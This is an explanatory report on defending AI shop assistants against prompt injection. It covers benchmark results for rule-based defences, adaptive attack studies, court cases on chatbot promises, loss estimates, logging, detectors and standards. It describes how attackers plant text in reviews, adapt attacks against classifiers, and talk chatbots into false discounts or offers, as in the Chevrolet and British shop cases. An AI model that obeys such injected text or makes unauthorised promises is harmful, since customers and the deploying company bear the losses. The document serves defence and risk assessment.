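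Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a simulated careless user who approves every change to the rules. Even so, attacks succeeded in only 1 per cent of cases. The initial rules alone had reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the rules and each proposed expansion, no attack succeeded.

The small replication by Narisetty and colleagues used the first eight tasks in each of three settings, a weak model that they ran themselves, and three repeats. In the office setting no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the security result comes only from banking and Slack. Progent had no effect on the share of banking tasks completed, but it reduced the share from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent in Slack and from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent in office work. It also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The weak model also wrote Progent's rules, which may explain why usefulness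 fell so much more than in the original study. A shop that runs its assistant on a small model to save money should expect results closer to the replication's.

Progent and CaMeL also depend on tool calls with clearly separated arguments. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted both to an agent that types free-form commands into a shell and found no measurable gain in security from either, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A shop has less reason to worry, because its tools can have a few fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount.

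### Why fixed tests may flatter these systems

The attacks in AgentDojo existed before the defences did. Narisetty and colleagues point out that filters and trained models also looked strong in such tests, until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The FIDES test has another weakness, which is that Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but the labels therefore fitted the attacks perfectly. A real deployer has to label fields without knowing which ones an attacker will use.

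These systems should still resist attacks better than filters do, because rewording a message doesn't change how code compares an argument with a rule. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, or influence whatever writes the rules. Narisetty and colleagues tried the second approach against Progent and succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with the fixed attack. They suspect that their text had also become less persuasive to the agent, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to the defence.

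*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader adaptive test of ten defences on five main models. The automated attacker revised its text over six rounds and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini, its success rate against a classifier called PIGuard rose from 0 to 28 per cent. Against DRIFT, which plans the tool calls in advance but also uses a model to judge suspicious instructions, the rate rose from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent. Against Progent it reached 7.7 per cent, but adapting did not help. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

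This is the best evidence so far that rules in code withstand adaptive attackers better than filters do. But the attacker had few rounds and no information about which defence it faced. An attacker who had read a deployer's rules could look for gaps in them. Ma and colleagues also treat the user as trusted, as AgentDojo does, so none of these results measures how well a design protects a shop from its customers.

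Fixed tests can overstate a system's usefulness as well as its security. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan mid-task. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first.

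CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent completed 3 to 25 per cent and DRIFT 12 to 37 per cent. Without a defence, three of the models completed 52 to 60 per cent and the fourth completed 10 per cent. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but this means little because it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues used a single, well-known form of attack, so their benchmark measures usefulness better than security.

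A shop can avoid some of this loss because it knows its own procedures. If changing an address always requires a confirmation code, the developers can build that step into the software, so the model doesn't have to discover it on a web page. Li and colleagues tested agents on the harder problem of working out how to use unfamiliar services.

Hu and colleagues propose a compromise for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. One model reads the untrusted text and may send a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters to a second model, which can act but never sees the text. A detector also screens each hint. On software repairs, the agent completed 62.5 per cent of tasks, about the same as an undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost. An adaptive attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 per cent. The design relies on short injections being weak and, unlike a rule in code, offers no formal guarantee.

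### When the customer's story has to decide

No design can keep untrusted text away from a decision about that text. For example, a shop that receives a message about a damaged heel wants the message to influence whether it pays.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often when the user lets outside text choose the action, for example by asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent in the two groups where the user had named the action. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11 per cent in every group, partly because they allowed only tools that read data for many open-ended tasks. That restriction would also prevent an assistant from paying a refund.

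The restricted answers in FIDES help with some of these tasks. Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that checks three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, adds the meeting to a calendar. A quarantined model answers yes or no, so an injection can cause an unwanted meeting but cannot make the assistant send the user's files to a stranger. This restriction does not protect a refund claim, because the attacker needs only a yes to get the money.

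An attacker may gain little from injection here that she could not gain by lying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about an assistant that forwards invoices to an accounts department. An attacker can use injection to get a file marked as an invoice, but she could also forge an invoice. Similarly, a customer who injects text into her refund claim gets a refund she could have got with a believable story. Injection might still achieve more than a lie, because it could make a model accept evidence that doesn't fit the claim, such as a photograph of the wrong shoes.

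The shop can reduce that difference by using the model only to sort claims, not to settle them. The model reads the customer's message and assigns it to one of four categories: missing parcel, damaged shoes, wrong item or something else. Each category leads to a check that does not depend on the message's wording, such as the courier's delivery record or an inspection of the returned shoes. An injection can change which check applies, but it can't bypass the check. The shop should assume that a dishonest customer will always end up in the category with the weakest check, and set the refund cap with that category in mind.

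A model can sometimes make a decision from trusted data alone. In one FIDES test, a user asked a banking agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the transaction descriptions, which strangers can write, so the model saw only details such as amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. A shop could similarly have a model decide many claims from the order value, the delivery scan and the number of earlier claims, without showing it the customer's explanation. This would be less fair to customers with unusual but true explanations, so they need a way to reach staff.

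Some claims can't be checked against any record. If a heel came off on the second day, the shop has only the customer's description and perhaps a photograph. CaMeL usually asks the user to approve the action, which is useless when the user is the one making the claim. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure. The shop can still ask for the shoes back before it pays, or accept the claim up to a limit, as it would if a clerk had read the same message.

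## What risk is left, and how does an organisation decide whether to accept it?

Even an assistant with no tools can harm people through what it writes. Authorisation checks can block actions such as refunds, but they don't stop the assistant from writing something misleading. A deployer that has limited every tool still has to decide whether to accept the payments its caps allow and the harm the assistant's text could cause.

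### Harm done by words alone

False advice hurts the customer who acts on it. If a planted review leads the shoe shop's assistant to recommend the wrong size, the customer has to send the shoes back, but similar text read by a pharmacy's assistant could make someone ill. A phishing message in a reply, like the one at bunq, also hurts the customer. Abusive text mostly hurts the company. The person who provoked it usually wants a screenshot, and the damage depends on how many people see it.

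An offer invented by a chatbot could cost the company money if it has to honour it. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. He posted screenshots, which spread widely, but he never got the car. The chatbot could only write replies, so the dealer mainly suffered embarrassment.

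Assistants also make false statements when nobody is attacking them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation is one of the top threats on OWASP's 2026 list by number of incidents, while prompt injection would not make the top ten on that measure. Controls on what an assistant can promise are therefore useful even without an attacker. The shop's software can insert prices, discounts and return periods into replies from its database, and the checkout can accept only discount codes the shop issued.

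### Does a manipulated promise bind the company?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise concerned an error, not an attack. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

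Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Someone who manipulates an assistant into making an offer would probably fail to show reasonable reliance. The visitor to the Chevrolet site, for example, could hardly have believed that the dealer meant to sell a car for a dollar. But an honest customer who receives a false offer because a stranger planted text in a review is in much the same position as Moffatt. That dispute would probably depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care, which the company would find harder to argue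 if it had ignored published warnings about injection.

A dispute at a small British business is closer to a case of a promise obtained by manipulation. Hinojosa retells it in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, from an anonymous Reddit post of February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80 per cent, then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The shop's system rejected the discount code, so the customer paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

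Hinojosa argues that companies should generally have to honour their chatbots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. It binds a company to its agent's agreement if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the agent could make it. Hinojosa thinks a standard disclaimer should not change that, though the customer's behaviour makes the British case easier to resolve.

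A Chinese court gave disclaimers more weight. In *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, Li (2026) describes a chatbot that gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the promise did not bind the developer. It also found that the developer had met its obligations, partly by warning users about possible errors. Nobody had attacked this chatbot either, and the user was asking for general information rather than dealing with a shop about its own goods.

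Regulators may be less lenient than the Hangzhou court. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, said in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices in the state.

None of these cases settles whether a promise binds a company when the customer obtained it by injection. The answer may differ between countries, so a deployer should not count on a disclaimer or on the customer's bad faith. The rejected discount code suggests that software that refuses to carry out invented offers is a more dependable protection, because the company still has its money and goods when a dispute begins.

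### Putting a figure on the loss

A deployer can make a rough estimate of the losses that remain:

expected loss = conversations × hostile share × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a large retailer's assistant has a million conversations a year, 0.1 per cent of them are attacks, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each loss is capped at 50 dollars. The retailer can then expect 1,000 attacks, 50 successes and a loss of 2,500 dollars a year. The table changes these invented figures one step at a time.

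| Situation | Attacks a year | Successes | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, with the cap | 1,000 | 50 | $50 | $2,500 |
| Ordinary year, larger loss | 1,000 | 50 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| A working method spreads, with the cap | 20,000 | 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 |
| A working method spreads, larger loss | 20,000 | 10,000 | $5,000 | $50 million |

The hostile share is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Public incident counts are a poor guide because, as OWASP explains, companies work hard to stop injections and fewer successful ones reach a public database. The retailer's staff can read a random sample of its own conversations, but if they read 3,000 and find no attack, the true share could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The success rate should come from tests of the retailer's own assistant by people who adapt their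 attacks. Errors in these numbers multiply, so if the hostile share, the success rate and the loss are each three times what the retailer thinks, the real total loss is 27 times its estimate.

A larger problem is that the formula treats the rates as stable. If the 1,000 attacks were independent, the retailer would nearly always see 36 to 64 successes a year and lose 1,800 to 3,200 dollars. But a method that works for one attacker may work for everyone who hears about it, as the one used on Instagram did. In the table's third row, attacks rise to 2 per cent of conversations and half of the attacks succeed, which makes the loss 200 times higher even though the cap still holds.

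Suppose the chance of such a year is one in twenty. The average yearly loss is then

0.95 × $2,500 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $27,375

More than nine tenths of this comes from the rare bad year. A retailer that based its estimate on several quiet years would see only the 2,500 dollars. A daily limit on total refunds helps because it holds regardless of the hostile share and the success rate.

An average is also misleading when a single loss has no cap. An average loss of 250,000 dollars a year could mean fifty losses of 5,000 dollars each year. It could also mean that one in a thousand successful attacks exposes the whole customer database, at a cost of 5 million dollars. With 50 successful attacks a year, that would happen about once in twenty years. The retailer can pay for fifty moderate losses out of its ordinary budget, but the large one might put it out of business.

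Much of the harm falls on customers, who had no say in the decision, so the estimate should include their losses even when the company doesn't bear them. For example, if a customer gives her password to a fake login page and the company never compensates her, its accounts won't show her loss.

### What to log, and when to switch off a tool

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include everything the model reads and writes as well as its use of tools. For the shoe shop, a useful record of a conversation would contain:

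- the logged-in account, if there is one
- the versions of the model and the system prompt
- the origin of each piece of text in the context, such as the number of a review
- each tool request, with its arguments, and why the software allowed or refused it
- the reply that the customer saw

Failed tool calls deserve particular attention. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failures can reveal it early. An honest customer may mistype an order number once or twice, but staff should review a conversation in which the assistant requests ten orders that belong to other people. These failures are a fairly reliable signal because they come from the authorisation check.

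Some attacks produce no failed calls. An attacker who learned a working method from others may succeed on the first attempt, and a false claim that a parcel is missing can stay within every limit. To detect these attacks, the shop has to track results, such as the number of missing-parcel refunds per thousand orders.

One failed attempt can look like a mistake, so the software should link attempts across conversations. It can compare accounts, payment cards, delivery addresses and the wording of messages. People in one household may share several of these, so a match justifies investigating an account but not closing it. For planted text, the origin matters more than the customer. If the assistant makes strange requests in thirty customers' conversations that all included the same review, staff should remove the review and take no action against the customers.

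When staff confirm an attack, they need a switch, built into ordinary code rather than the system prompt, that turns off one tool without shutting down the whole assistant. If attackers are abusing missing-parcel refunds, the software can refuse every request for the refund tool and send the claims to employees, while the assistant keeps answering questions about sizes and deliveries.

The company should decide beforehand who may use the switch and on what evidence, because an employee who notices a problem at night may otherwise wait for a manager. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires companies to write, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. It also recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. For an assistant, restoring that state includes deleting false notes from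 stored memory.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. Customers mention addresses, illnesses and money problems, and a thief who gets into the logs can read all of it. ETSI's standard requires the company to tell customers how it will use and store their data, including whether employees may review it. EU data protection law also forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it.

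A shop could therefore delete the text of most conversations after a short time and keep tool call records for longer. But Meta took 44 days to find its breach, so in a similar case a company that deleted text after 30 days would have lost the text of the earliest attacks, though its tool call records would still show which accounts to repair. It seems a sensible compromise to keep text longer only for conversations where a tool call failed or staff opened an investigation. The software should also remove passwords and card numbers before it stores anything.

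### Why most alarms are false

The retailer might also add a detector that reads each conversation and alerts staff to likely attacks. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations. In a year it flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 honest conversations. The share of alarms that are correct is

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

So only about 9 per cent of alarms are correct. The classifier that screened the shoe shop's messages had the same weakness, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. If only 0.01 per cent of conversations were hostile, less than 1 per cent of alarms would be correct.

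In this example, checking about 30 alarms a day at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, which is manageable. But employees who find eleven false alarms for every real one may stop looking closely.

Catching more attacks would barely improve the figure. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, only 9.1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of honest conversations would raise the figure to 49 per cent.

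Combining the detector with other evidence would make a larger share of alarms correct. Suppose 30 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of honest conversations contain a refused tool call, and that in each group refusals occur independently of the detector's alarms. About 285 attacks and 10 honest conversations would then show both signs, so 97 per cent of the combined alarms would be correct. The retailer would miss the other 715 attacks if it relied on the combination alone. It could call an employee at once when both signs appear, and take a milder step when only the detector raises an alarm, such as sending the customer's next refund to staff.

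A detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks can also miss every attack that succeeds. In this example the detector misses 50 attacks, and 50 attacks succeed. These could be the same 50, because an attacker skilled enough to steer the assistant may also know how to make the attack look ordinary. The retailer should therefore ask how many successful attacks a detector catches, not just how many attempts.

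### Standards and law in late 2026

ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It covers AI systems that organisations put into use, including generative ones, but not systems that academics build only for research. The standard requires companies to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function needs, and to test the system before deployment. It also recommends using independent security testers.

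ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after companies apply controls. The introduction to its standard names indirect prompt injection as a distinctive risk, but the provisions refer more broadly to adversarial attacks. A deployer therefore has to work out for itself that the required testing should include hostile text in reviews and payment references. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

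OWASP's list is voluntary too. The current edition, published on 3 August, links its risks to other security frameworks (OWASP, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, its main advice on prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. To counter attackers who run up the deployer's computing bill, OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make. In June it released a framework that companies can use to judge how well they govern AI agents.

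The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more specific guidance. It published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers customer service, among other uses, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

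A second NIST project will produce overlays, which are sets of security controls selected from NIST's general catalogue for particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for language-model assistants and for agents. As of 20 October 2026, the only overlay available, even in outline, was for predictive AI. The project was renamed that month, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so it appears in older references as COSAiS.

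The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its cybersecurity article applies only to high-risk systems. The original 2024 wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Someone who plants text in a review fits that description well, but a customer who misuses the chat fits it less well because the company has invited her to use the system.

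This rule probably doesn't cover most shops' AI assistants. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and certain kinds of credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, but not answering questions about orders and refunds. The recruiter's screening tool would therefore qualify, and a bank's assistant that helped to decide who gets a loan might too.

The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that amendments extending the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law presumes that companies comply if they follow official harmonised standards. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk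 systems had appeared, covering quality management.

Once the rules apply, deployers of high-risk systems will also have duties during operation. The original wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend it and notify the authorities if it presents a risk. It also requires them to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

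One part of the Act already affects ordinary customer service. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, providers have had to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The law firm CMS gives a chatbot for customer queries as an example, and puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Telling customers that they are dealing with AI does not stop an injection. For now, a shop whose assistant misleads customers or loses their data faces more legal risk from data protection and consumer law, which apply whatever technology it used.

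### What the supplier must do and what the deployer must do

ETSI divides most duties between developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system, and system operators, who put it into use. The table applies this division to a company that buys access to a model and runs an assistant on it. Items marked "recommended" are not requirements.

| Matter | Model supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Threats nobody can fix | Tells the deployer about them | Adds them to its threat model and tells users |
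| Testing | Tests before release; shares the findings (recommended) | Tests the assistant before launch |
| Model updates | Supplies security fixes; tests a major update like a new model (recommended) | Tells users before it changes the model |
| Logs | Records changes to prompts and settings (recommended) | Records what users and the system do |
| Incidents | Has a tested plan | Has a tested plan |

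A shop that writes its own software around a bought model is probably both a developer and an operator under these definitions, so it has duties from both columns. ETSI also requires companies to repeat evaluations of released models they intend to use. This matters because a new model may follow injected instructions that the old one ignored, and the supplier cannot test it with the shop's tools and rules.

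If the shop buys a complete assistant from another company, it has to check that company's security before relying on the assistant. A contract may let the shop recover money from the supplier after an attack, but the contract is unlikely to satisfy customers. The tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot even though the airline did not say what kind of system it was.

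### Uses that should not go ahead

When a company decides whether to create an AI system, ETSI requires it to document the business need, the security risks and its plans for reducing those risks. If that assessment shows that the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises considering not using a language model.

The business case against this caution is serious. An assistant answers at any hour, and the alternative may be a long wait, like the weeks that some Instagram users spent trying to recover their accounts. Human staff also make mistakes and believe false stories. Suppose the assistant saves the large retailer three dollars per conversation, or 3 million dollars a year. Even the expected loss of 250,000 dollars is much smaller than the saving the company would give up by refusing to launch.

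Hinojosa discusses a related objection, that liability for chatbots' promises would discourage companies from trying new technology. The reply is that liability encourages companies to make chatbots more accurate, set clearer limits and keep people involved, and that customers should not have to pay for innovation.

The business case is convincing when the loss is capped and the company bears it. The retailer can reasonably accept some undeserved 50-dollar refunds in return for faster service. The case is much weaker for an uncapped loss, because a yearly saving of 3 million dollars does not cover a 5-million-dollar breach in the year it happens. It is weaker still when customers bear the loss and the company keeps the saving.

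The retailer can also usually deploy only part of the assistant. If nine conversations in ten are about sizes, deliveries and ordinary returns, it can leave out the most dangerous tool and still save about 2.7 million dollars. It should therefore decide on each tool separately, and record the worst loss, who would bear it and what would prompt a review of the decision, such as a new model, a new source of text or a sudden rise in failed tool calls.

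On this basis, an assistant should not decide from a conversation alone who owns an account, and a public assistant should not be able to search every customer's records. The hardest cases are those where automation would help most, such as when a customer has lost both her password and access to her old email address. Keeping the decision away from the model protects her account from impostors, but she can then recover it only if the company pays someone to check her identity.
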